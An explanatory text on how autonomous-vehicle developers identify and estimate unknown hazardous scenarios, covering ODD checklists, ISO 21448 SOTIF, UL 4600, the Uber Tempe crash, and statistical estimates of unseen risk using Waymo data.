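One response to such gaps is to pool what engineers already know. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) give a checklist based on their experience with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects. It covers the ODD, the objects and events a vehicle must detect and respond to, the maneuvers it makes, and how it manages faults.

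The entries go well beyond roads and weather. They include temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation, chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, smashed insects on a sensor, endangered species, and delivery robots that a self-driving car may have to interact with.

Koopman and Fratrik want developers to consider combinations across all four areas, and either show that the vehicle handles each one or declare it out of scope. If each area had just 20 entries, there would be 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. They warn against dismissing a combination just because it is unlikely, since in a large fleet some vehicle will often encounter something unlikely. They also warn that a combination can be dangerous even if developers have dealt with each of its parts, as with the freezing rain.

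They call their list "almost certainly incomplete". Koopman also posted the ODD part on his blog, as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), and asked what was missing. A reader suggested malicious exploitation. The full checklist already covered attacks under other headings, but the exchange shows how easily people find another entry when asked. The list's stated purpose is only to prevent surprises from factors that the industry already knows about but a particular team has overlooked.

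*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) presents a more systematic method, called GOBI, for generating the entries. It starts with an *ontology* (a structured vocabulary of things on and around roads) and a list of *guidewords* for ways that something can be abnormal, such as "malfunctioning", "unsecured" or "exploding". An analyst combines each thing with each guideword and discards combinations that make no sense. The results include "exploding manhole".

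Manhole explosions are more common than they sound. New York City's firefighters responded to them almost 4,000 times from 2009 to 2018, or about once a day, according to Czarnecki. Smoke sometimes rises from the vents for minutes before an explosion, and a car could learn to recognize it.

Crossing a list of 50 guidewords with a list of 100 entities produces 5,000 candidates from 150 entries, and each new entity adds 50 more. If the delivery robot's makers crossed "unusual" with "recipient", they might think of the household robot that comes to collect a parcel. They would think of the police cordon only if something in one of their lists suggested it.

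In GOBI, the analyst also searches for public recordings of each hazard, mostly from dashcams, and often finds new hazards while doing so. The catalog now has at least 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. About 100 came from the first round of crossing lists, which Czarnecki did with help from the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5. The other 70% or so came from finding and analyzing recordings.

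This suggests that observing the world reveals many things that even a systematic search through a vocabulary misses. But the proportion is only a rough measure of what the first round overlooked. Czarnecki notes a tension between broad categories and specialized ones, and the catalog has many subclasses of objects that don't belong on a road. An analyst who preferred broader categories would have counted fewer new hazards. A longer first round might also have found more of these hazards.

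Recordings also have gaps. People often post videos of someone riding on the roof of a car, but hardly anyone has filmed an earthquake while crossing a bridge. Most of the recordings come from the United States and Canada, and most show human drivers, so hazards specific to automated vehicles may be missing. Czarnecki says the catalog is incomplete and needs continual additions, but he considers it useful to regulators, who could require companies to show that their vehicles handle the situations it lists.

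### The UN regulations of 2026

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles, according to UNECE (2026), the UN commission that hosts the forum.

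UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) explains how to apply the regulations' requirements, including those on ODDs and on performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. According to records of the negotiations, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the regulations, said that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

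Manufacturers have much of the responsibility for identifying the scenarios that matter. UN News reports that they must have audited safety management systems for the product's whole life and must show, through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, that the product poses no unreasonable risk. The automated system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. That standard can apply to situations nobody listed. For example, a competent driver would stop at police tape across an empty street, so the system should too.

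After approval, manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform, and each vehicle must store safety-relevant data. This can show them conditions missing from their ODDs, but only if there is a record of the event. If an automated car drove into an evacuated street and out again without a collision or hard braking, its ODD monitor might never report that the car had left its ODD. A recorder that saved data only after ODD exits, collisions or hard braking would then save nothing, and the manufacturer would depend on a police officer to report the car.

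## Unknown hazardous scenarios in the SOTIF standard

A delivery robot that rolls under police tape is working as its makers specified. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for machines that are dangerous without being broken. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. ISO (2022) published the first full edition in June 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019. The standard applies to road vehicles, from emergency braking systems to driverless cars, but its concepts also fit a sidewalk robot.

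### Danger without a fault

The older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken circuit or a software bug. It assumes that a vehicle is safe as long as it does what its makers intended. ISO 21448 drops that assumption and looks for *functional insufficiencies*, of which there are two kinds:

- *Insufficiency of specification*: The specification leaves something out or asks for the wrong thing. One of ISO's examples is a car that can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included the sign.
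- *Performance insufficiency*: The system can't do something well enough, for example because its sensors have a limited range.

A missing column in the delivery robot's table is an insufficiency of specification. If the table has a column for obstacles but the robot's camera can't distinguish a fire hose from a crack in the paving, the camera's limitation is a performance insufficiency.

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can treat the same component differently. ISO 26262 rates a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they can control it. If the combined rating is low, ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways. Perception software that wrongly reports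 a suitable highway could switch the feature on where the driver still needs to steer. The feature received only the quality management rating under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 still required an assessment of the remaining risk.

Under ISO 21448, engineers can set a hazard aside only if people can generally control it or if it causes no harm, regardless of exposure, which is how often people encounter the situation. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, consider this a step backward from ISO 26262 and complain that ISO gives no reason for it. Leaving out exposure seems sensible for unfamiliar situations, though, because engineers can't say how often a situation occurs if nobody has recorded it.

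### From a triggering condition to harm

ISO describes accidents as a chain that starts with a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance that activates a functional insufficiency. The vehicle then behaves hazardously. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on who is nearby and whether someone regains control in time. In one of ISO's examples, a car on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The rest of the chain could look like this:

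| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A sign on a bend looks like a vehicle ahead |
| Functional insufficiency | The software sometimes confuses signs with vehicles |
| Hazardous behavior | The car brakes hard on a clear road |
| Hazardous event | Another car is following closely |
| Loss of control | Its driver can't brake in time |
| Harm | The collision injures someone |

One circumstance can start several chains of events. Putze and colleagues give the example of sheets of ice on a truck's roof. A car that can't detect the ice follows at its usual distance, and the ice falls on it. A car that reacts to the falling ice might swerve into a vehicle in the next lane.

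They also found that the definitions are circular. ISO defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by their contribution to hazardous behavior, but it never defines hazardous behavior, and its diagrams explain that term using the other two. Putze and colleagues suggest starting from harm instead, defining a hazard as a potential source of harm and hazardous behavior as behavior that can lead to a hazard. This removes the circularity, but ISO also defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality". Putze and colleagues point out that what engineers intend, what they write down and what society wants can all differ.

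### The four areas

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behavior. The examples here are for the delivery robot:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: rain freezing on the sidewalk | Area 1: an adult walking past |
| Unknown | Area 3: a police cordon, before anyone thought of it | Area 4: a brass band across the street, before anyone thought of it |

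The aim is to enlarge area 1 by shrinking areas 2 and 3. A hazardous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when engineers discover it, then to area 1 when they change the robot so that it handles the scenario safely. Scenarios can also move in the other direction. Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the robot as well as its surroundings, so a software update that makes the robot faster could make a harmless scenario hazardous without anyone noticing.

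Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. If engineers find 99 of 100 hazardous scenarios but miss one that is a common cause of death, area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) contains only one scenario but still poses a high risk.

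### What ISO requires

Before testing, a company must set an *acceptance criterion*, which defines how much risk is acceptable, for example as a maximum number of accidents per kilometer. One common rationale is that a new system should be at least as safe as what it replaces. The company then turns the criterion into a *validation target* it can test, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behavior.

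*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through ISO's example of an emergency braking system, which must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. In a country where people drive 600 billion kilometers a year and have 300,000 such collisions, the system could brake without cause at most once per two million kilometers. This limit is strict in one respect, since most unnecessary braking doesn't end in a collision.

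In one of ISO's examples, a company accepts one injury per 100 million kilometers from unnecessary braking. If another car is close behind in one of every ten unnecessary stops, its driver fails to stop in one of ten such cases, and one in ten of the resulting collisions injures someone, then 1,000 unnecessary stops cause one injury on average. The system may therefore brake unnecessarily once per 100,000 kilometers.

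Putze and colleagues object that these fractions depend on the car. One that prefers highways, for instance, will spend more time behind trucks. The calculation also considers only one hazardous behavior, although several can cause the same harm. They propose adding up all the chains, where T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behavior and E a hazardous event:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(harm | E, B, T)

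The sum covers the *known* combinations of T, B and E, and Putze and colleagues explicitly assume that harm arises only from combinations someone has identified. The formula can therefore limit the risk from area 2, but it leaves out area 3.

Clause 10 of the SOTIF standard covers known hazardous scenarios. Engineers test the sensors, the planning software and the whole vehicle, and the risk is acceptable if the probability of these scenarios stays within the validation targets. Clause 11 requires engineers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. They can't assess unknown scenarios one by one, so they need statistical arguments about how much remains unseen.

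Clause 13, which ISO added in 2022, requires the company to set up a process before release for monitoring vehicles in use. The company must reconsider the risk if a new hazard appears or an assumption about traffic rules or the environment stops being true. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, recorders in the car can capture emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers by the driver and stops in a minimal risk condition.

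An ISO working group began work on a second edition in October 2025, and ISO lists it as an approved project that will replace the 2022 edition. Its scope summary is still the same as in 2022.

### Looking for what nobody has thought of

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the methods ISO suggests for finding insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The search starts on paper, with methods that include analyzing requirements, boundary values and experience from the field. For the delivery robot, an analyst might ask what happens at exactly the steepest permitted slope. Paper methods work best on conditions the analyst can already name.

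Field testing doesn't have that limitation, because a real street contains things that nobody put there for the test, but it is slow. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the distance that test cars must drive and found that all of them had gaps or other substantial shortcomings. They also found no alternative that could fully replace field testing, even though the distances become impractical for highly automated cars.

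Simulation is much faster. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios. Most methods derived scenarios from recorded traffic, and very few chose them at random. Random choice can produce combinations that no analyst would have considered, but it uses a lot of computing time on uneventful trips. Optimization methods instead score each scenario and adjust its details to improve the score. One of them keeps reducing the area into which the car can safely drive.

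A search for danger alone will mostly find obviously dangerous situations, such as a truck swerving into the car at close range. Singh, van Hassel and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios*, therefore gave each scenario a score that combines how critical it is, how unexpected it is, and how probable it is given recorded traffic. They applied the method to an intersection and reported scenarios that were both unknown and unsafe.

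*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for unknown hazardous scenarios for robots by running AI-generated layouts in a simulator. If a layout makes the robot's navigation software violate a safety boundary, the system records it as an area 3 scenario, with a description that lets engineers reproduce the failure.

These searches can find dangerous combinations that nobody considered, which addresses one of the three reasons why a list of situations is hard to finish. They are much less useful for finding new kinds of things. If a simulator contains crates, ramps and pedestrians, a search can find an arrangement in which the robot gets stuck, but it can't test a police cordon unless someone has modeled one. Even with a cordon in the model, the search would detect the robot rolling under the tape as a problem only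 if the simulator counted that as a failure.

### Unknown to whom?

The four areas depend on someone's knowledge, which people usually take to be the engineers'. In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Madala and Do argued that one should also consider the knowledge of the vehicle and of each machine-learning model inside it. They call something an *unknown known* if an agent has the knowledge to identify it but overlooks it, and an *unknown unknown* if the agent lacks that knowledge and doesn't notice it either.

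| Perspective | Unknown known | Unknown unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | They know that people differ in appearance, but assume the model recognizes everyone equally well | They have never considered a pedestrian in a reflective costume |
| Vehicle | The laser scanner detects a pedestrian, but the software gives priority to cameras that don't | Snow falls on a car that nobody prepared for snow |
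| Learned model | It recognizes a pedestrian in one video frame and not in the next | Its training data lacked people in a certain type of clothing |

A car "knows" things only figuratively, but the distinction helps engineers choose a remedy. If the laser scanner detected the pedestrian, they need to make the software use that information, not install a better sensor. If the training data lacked a type of clothing, they can add examples or rely on a sensor that clothing doesn't affect.

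The engineers' and the model's perspectives can also differ. A model that stops recognizing a pedestrian between two frames has missed something it can identify, and its engineers may not know that this ever happens. A scenario unknown to the engineers may still cause no trouble, because models generalize beyond their training data and may correctly recognize a costume that no engineer thought of.

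### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The crash predates even the preliminary version of ISO 21448, but it closely fits the standard's causal model.

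The car's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. Two features of this design mattered in Tempe. The software didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only by continuously tracking someone as a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's classification changed.

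| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
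| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected Herzberg early but kept starting over. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. It was traveling at 39 mph when it hit her.

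Those limits were a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared, reached at a rate of no more than 5 meters per second cubed. Within them, a car at 44.6 mph would need about 42 meters to stop, so it would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. By that time, the sensors had been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds.

In ISO's terms, the triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The missing goal, the discarded positions and the restrictions on braking were insufficiencies of specification, because the software did what its design required. The hazardous behavior was continuing toward Herzberg at about 44 mph.

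The rule for the catch-all class "other" was to treat the object as stationary and ignore it unless it was directly in the car's path. Because every object fell into some class and every class had a rule, the rules would have passed a check for internal completeness.

The safety operator could still have prevented the crash, but she was looking down toward her phone. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. ISO calls such inattention *indirect misuse*, because it doesn't cause the hazardous behavior but makes it harder to control. NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, along with weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs. Volvo's built-in emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to the company's simulations, but Uber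 had disabled it.

Uber already knew about this scenario. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally encountering people who crossed midblock, and the company trained operators for it. It was a known hazardous scenario that the company as a whole had left to the operators, and at most an unknown known for the engineers. The engineers may not have foreseen how badly the changing classifications would combine with the rule that discarded past positions.

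For the vehicle, the crossing was also an unknown known, because the sensors had repeatedly located Herzberg. The crossing is harder to categorize for the learned model, which could recognize pedestrians in general, because the record of its classifications can't show whether its training had included people pushing bicycles.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can't prevent a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Neither change required Uber to discover anything new about how people cross roads.

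### Criticisms of the standard

Birkemeyer and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 requires engineers to reduce the unknown hazardous area without specifying how to generate scenarios or measure whether they have covered enough. They conclude that scenarios from existing techniques don't meet the standard's requirements. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, which is based on a draft, adds that the standard doesn't explain how to combine simulation with track tests and real driving. ISO says the standard offers "a general argument framework and guidance", which is less than these critics want. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, and researchers such as Singh and colleagues are developing search methods to fill the gap. Requiring a single method might also do harm, because every company would then miss the same things.

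Area 3 also can't be measured directly, because nobody can count scenarios that nobody has thought of. Any count would also depend on how finely the scenarios are divided, as with the hazards in Czarnecki's GOBI catalog. Clause 11 instead limits the *risk* from these scenarios. A company can record how often its cars behave hazardously without having predicted the causes. In principle, this removes the need to count scenarios, but it makes the case for safety depend on how much driving the company has observed and how closely that driving resembles future use.

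People may also take "known" to mean "handled", because a hazard in the database no longer looks like a gap. The standard doesn't allow this inference, since area 2 is for scenarios that are known and still hazardous, and clause 10 requires engineers to evaluate them. But Putze and colleagues note that ISO 21448 contains few binding requirements, that these are rather abstract, and that a company may evaluate all its risks qualitatively. A company could therefore write "operators will handle jaywalkers" next to a known hazard and call the risk acceptable, and whether anyone challenged this would depend on the assessor.

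### Surprises in operation under UL 4600

UL 4600, a 2020 standard, organizes the evaluation of autonomous products around a safety case. According to Madala and Do, it addresses unknowns in many places, including the safety argument, the product's life cycle and its *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. It also suggests feedback loops in which companies collect surprises over time and change the design in response. Putze and colleagues count it among the standards with more binding requirements than ISO 21448.

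The delivery robot's safety case might claim that a stopped robot always leaves room for a wheelchair to pass. If a resident's photograph shows a robot blocking the sidewalk, the claim is false, and the company has to find out why. Nobody needs to have predicted the cause, which could be a street fair, a snowbank or another robot. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 also requires companies to learn from vehicles in use, so the two standards have moved closer together since 2019. The main difference is where the investigation starts. An engineer using ISO's causal model looks for the condition that triggered a hazardous behavior, while one using a safety case can start with a claim that proved false, even if the robot's behavior looked normal and nobody has been hurt.

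## Estimating how much remains unseen

ISO 21448 requires companies to limit the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios, which nobody can examine one by one. A company can still estimate how much it has missed by counting how often each type of event appears in its records. It has probably missed many types if many of the recorded ones appear only once, and few if every recorded type appears dozens of times.

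### Counting the types seen once

The *Good-Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses this idea to approximate the chance that the next unusual encounter is of a new type. Suppose the delivery robot's makers have logged 50,000 unusual encounters and sorted them into types, and 90 of the types appear exactly once. The chance is then about 90 / 50,000 = 0.18%.

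If we remove a random encounter from the log, its type will be missing from the other 49,999 only if it was the sole example of that type, which is true of 90 encounters in 50,000. The next encounter is in nearly the same position, with 50,000 others to match instead of 49,999, so its chance of being a new type is also about 90 in 50,000.

Statisticians call the combined probability of all unseen types the *missing mass*. If type i has probability pᵢ, the expected missing mass after n encounters is

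Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected number of types seen once, divided by n, is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The two formulas differ only by one in the exponent, which hardly matters when n is 50,000. Nobody has to assume how many types exist or how common each one is.

The estimate has sampling error. If the log also has 40 types that appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13% to 0.23%.

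We can't work out from the missing mass how many types remain unseen or how dangerous they are. Ten types that each make up 0.018% of encounters would give the same 0.18% as 10,000 types a thousand times rarer. If the fleet has 200 unusual encounters a day, it will meet a new type roughly every three days. If one in 50 of those first encounters injures someone, that is an injury about every four and a half months. The makers could estimate the injury rate from the fleet's first encounters with the known types.

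### Miles without a death

A company may have no events to count for the worst outcomes. Under the *rule of three*, if something hasn't happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below about 3/n. A robot that has crossed tram tracks 600 times without getting stuck could still get stuck on as many as about one crossing in 200.

The rule follows from the chance of never seeing an event of probability p in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 2.996/n.

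In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving test cars covered about 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015.

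One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them.

A fleet can now drive the shorter distance, 275 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, and its safety page gives 271.3 million through June. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July. Waymo reached these totals by carrying passengers, so the evidence arrived after the cars were in service, as Kalra and Paddock expected.

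The 275 million miles also have to be free of deaths. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's own comparisons include crashes regardless of fault, though someone asking whether its software is dangerous might leave this death out. Counting one death adds 160 million miles to the requirement, or more than nine months of driving at Waymo's recent pace. Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

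The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Even if Waymo was lucky and would average closer to nine over that distance, the reduction would still be about 85%.

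An outside study of an earlier period also favors Waymo, though less consistently. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. Overall, the cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Smart Cities Dive reports that the study covered 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers.

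Crash counts include the effects of hazards nobody has named. But a low total doesn't show whether the remaining danger comes from a few hazards or many, which greatly affects how easily a company can reduce it.

### Two fleets with the same record

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) compared two fleets that each encounter an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One fleet's surprises come from 100 hazards, and the other's come from 100,000 hazards, each a thousand times rarer. Both fleets drive a billion test miles, and engineers fix every hazard they see. The last two rows show the Good-Turing estimate applied to the results.

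| | Few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each one occurs once per | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of hazards seen | Practically all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |
| Hazards seen exactly once | Practically none | About 990 |
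| Chance that the next surprise is new, before fixes | About 0% | About 99% |

The second fleet's engineers fix nearly a thousand hazards and improve safety by 1%. To halve the rate of surprises this way, the fleet would have to drive about 69 billion miles, which would take Waymo almost 350 years at its recent pace.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when its rare events are so numerous that they matter in total. A company can't detect a heavy tail from the crash rate, since both fleets start with the same rate, but it can from the log. If nearly all the surprises in the log are first-time ones, the company should not expect to become much safer by fixing them one at a time.

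Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argued only that a heavy tail distribution *could* defeat a cycle of driving, failing and fixing, and he put a question mark after the term on his slide. He is more definite in his later essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that companies, after spending tens of billions of dollars, have realized that there are too many rare situations to catch them all. He compares collecting driving data to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets, which would probably not include a grand prize.

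Many of these situations are combinations of familiar things. When a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, a self-driving car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then drive on. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. The car's training data surely include people, poles and stop signs, but they may not include enough examples of each combination.

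The comparison between the fleets assumes that each fix removes exactly one hazard. A general fix, such as the rule that the delivery robot must be able to see ten meters ahead, can remove many at once. Koopman's 2018 post also recommends generalizing from road data to classes of unusual situations. A fleet with 100,000 hazards might therefore need far fewer than 100,000 fixes.

Some fixes don't work, though. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 after incidents in construction zones, made corrections, and gradually resumed the service from late July. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. Six days later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing that incident and a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles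 holding back traffic. Construction zones were a known hazard by then, so even a perfect estimate of what remained unseen would not have included them. Koopman speculates that retraining has become less reliable because companies now use *end-to-end* learning, in which a single learned system turns sensor data into driving decisions, and because it is hard to find the data that will change one bad behavior.

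A fleet can be safe now even if the tail is heavy. Waymo's crash record is good whatever the shape of the distribution. But if the tail is heavy, fixing hazards one by one will be slow, so further improvement will have to come from general fixes and from safe responses to unfamiliar situations.

### Measuring the completeness of a scenario database

Companies and researchers collect driving scenarios in databases and use them to test automated cars. To judge whether a database is complete, they first have to decide what counts as one scenario. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2022) compares several published definitions and accepts that none is correct for every purpose. It defines scenarios for testing cars and groups them into *scenario categories*, such as a car approaching a pedestrian crossing,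 so that they can be counted.

One method treats completeness as a *coupon collector's problem*, like working out how many packets of cards someone must buy to complete a set. As *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) explains, Hauer and colleagues introduce a new category with a probability chosen in advance, then calculate how many scenarios a dataset needs to cover every category with a given level of confidence.

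By the rule of three, a dataset needs about 30,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of including a category that makes up one scenario in 10,000. For a 95% chance of including all of 100 categories, each that rare, it needs about 76,000. If each category is ten times rarer, the dataset has to be ten times larger. Unlike the Good-Turing estimate, this calculation requires an analyst to choose a probability for a category that nobody has observed.

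De Gelder and colleagues have also described scenarios with tags and used a statistical estimate of their distribution to assess how well a dataset covers an ODD. According to the 2025 paper, this method relies heavily on expert knowledge and can't detect unknown scenarios outside the tags. The paper instead analyzes *clusters*, or groups of similar scenarios. Clustering can reveal groups that no expert named, but someone still has to choose the measurements that determine similarity. If no measurement describes what the police are doing, a cordon may be grouped with a quiet street.

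Published coverage figures can be very high. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) tests its metrics on more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, taken from HighD, a collection of vehicle movements on German highways. The metrics measure how fully the scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the operational design domain (ODD) and everything relevant in the recordings. Coverage reached 100% under certain conditions, and where it fell short, the metrics showed which data to add. However, they measure coverage only of aspects that someone had already specified. The paper leaves measuring the completeness of the data and scenarios to future research.

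The choice of categories can greatly change the measured coverage. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) classified the same 113,767 segments of simulated driving under several schemes. One coarse scheme reached 97% coverage, with a single class missing. A scheme limited to distinctions relevant to pedestrians exceeded 90%. The scheme that combined all the distinctions reached 26% and left 3,702 classes unseen, too many to analyze in detail.

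The simulated cars drove the same distance in each case, so the difference between 97% and 26% comes entirely from the vocabulary. Under another scheme, 15 of the 175 classes that appeared accounted for about three-quarters of the segments, so more driving of the same kind would mostly produce more segments in those 15.

### What the estimates assume

Good-Turing and the rule of three both treat observations as *independent draws*, meaning one observation doesn't make another more likely. But encounters on a street are often connected. If a street fair blocks 20 robots, the log gets 20 entries for one event, and the fair no longer counts as a type seen once. Suppose the log's 50,000 encounters come from only 30,000 separate occasions, and 60 types that appear several times each come from a single occasion. Counting by occasion instead of by encounter raises the number of types seen once from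 90 to 150, and the estimate rises from 0.18% (90/50,000) to 0.5% (150/30,000).

The same problem affects evidence of success. Waymo's cars crossed dark traffic signals at many different junctions during the San Francisco outage. Each crossing tested the cars, but all the crossings together were only one test of how the service copes with a power cut.

A catalog of hazards would be an even worse basis for a Good-Turing estimate. Analysts searched for the recordings in Czarnecki's GOBI catalog, for example, so a hazard with only one recording may be common but hard to find on video.

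The estimates also hold only if the future resembles the period in the log. A company that expands to a new city or changes its robots can meet new types much more often than estimated from its old log. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has limited freeway mileage, and none of the cities included gets much snow. The 271.3 million miles are therefore weak evidence about freeway construction zones and no evidence about blizzards. A crash count would have missed the incidents near Burlingame anyway, since Waymo says they caused no collisions or injuries.

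Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo changes its software and vehicles so often that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven in the past. Waymo answers that splitting the record by software version would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers also pool different versions when they study features like automatic emergency braking. Waymo evaluates each new release separately before using it.

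This seems a reasonable way to judge whether Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers so far, but it is less convincing as an upper limit on the risk from the next version. At 50 million miles a quarter, driving 275 million miles takes more than 16 months, so a company that restarted the count with every major update might never finish.

The remaining assumption is that someone has decided what counts as a type, and the figure of 90 depends on that decision. If the robot's makers put every unusual encounter into one type, no type appears exactly once and the estimate is zero. If they make every encounter its own type, the estimate is 100%. The robot's event log, with its five types, would also give zero.

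A sensible middle course is to group two encounters as one type if the robot should respond to them in the same way. A scooter and a suitcase lying on the sidewalk would then be one type, and a household robot collecting a parcel would be another. But people have to judge which responses are right, and they can only consider differences they notice. Estimating what is missing from one vocabulary therefore depends on a second one, made up of the distinctions people draw, which may also have gaps.

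The 0.18% covers only encounters that someone recognized as unusual, so it leaves out misfiled events, such as a fire hose labeled "path clear". Suppose the robots had another 5,000 unusual encounters that the software recorded as routine, and 500 of these were the only examples of their type. Including them would raise the estimate to 590 / 55,000, or about 1.1%.

The makers can look for such events by having people watch randomly chosen footage that the software classified as uneventful. If they watch 3,000 separate minutes and find no misfiled events, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one per 1,000 minutes. But 100 robots working ten hours a day produce 60,000 minutes of footage, so the result is still consistent with up to about 60 misfiled events a day.

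## Out-of-distribution detection

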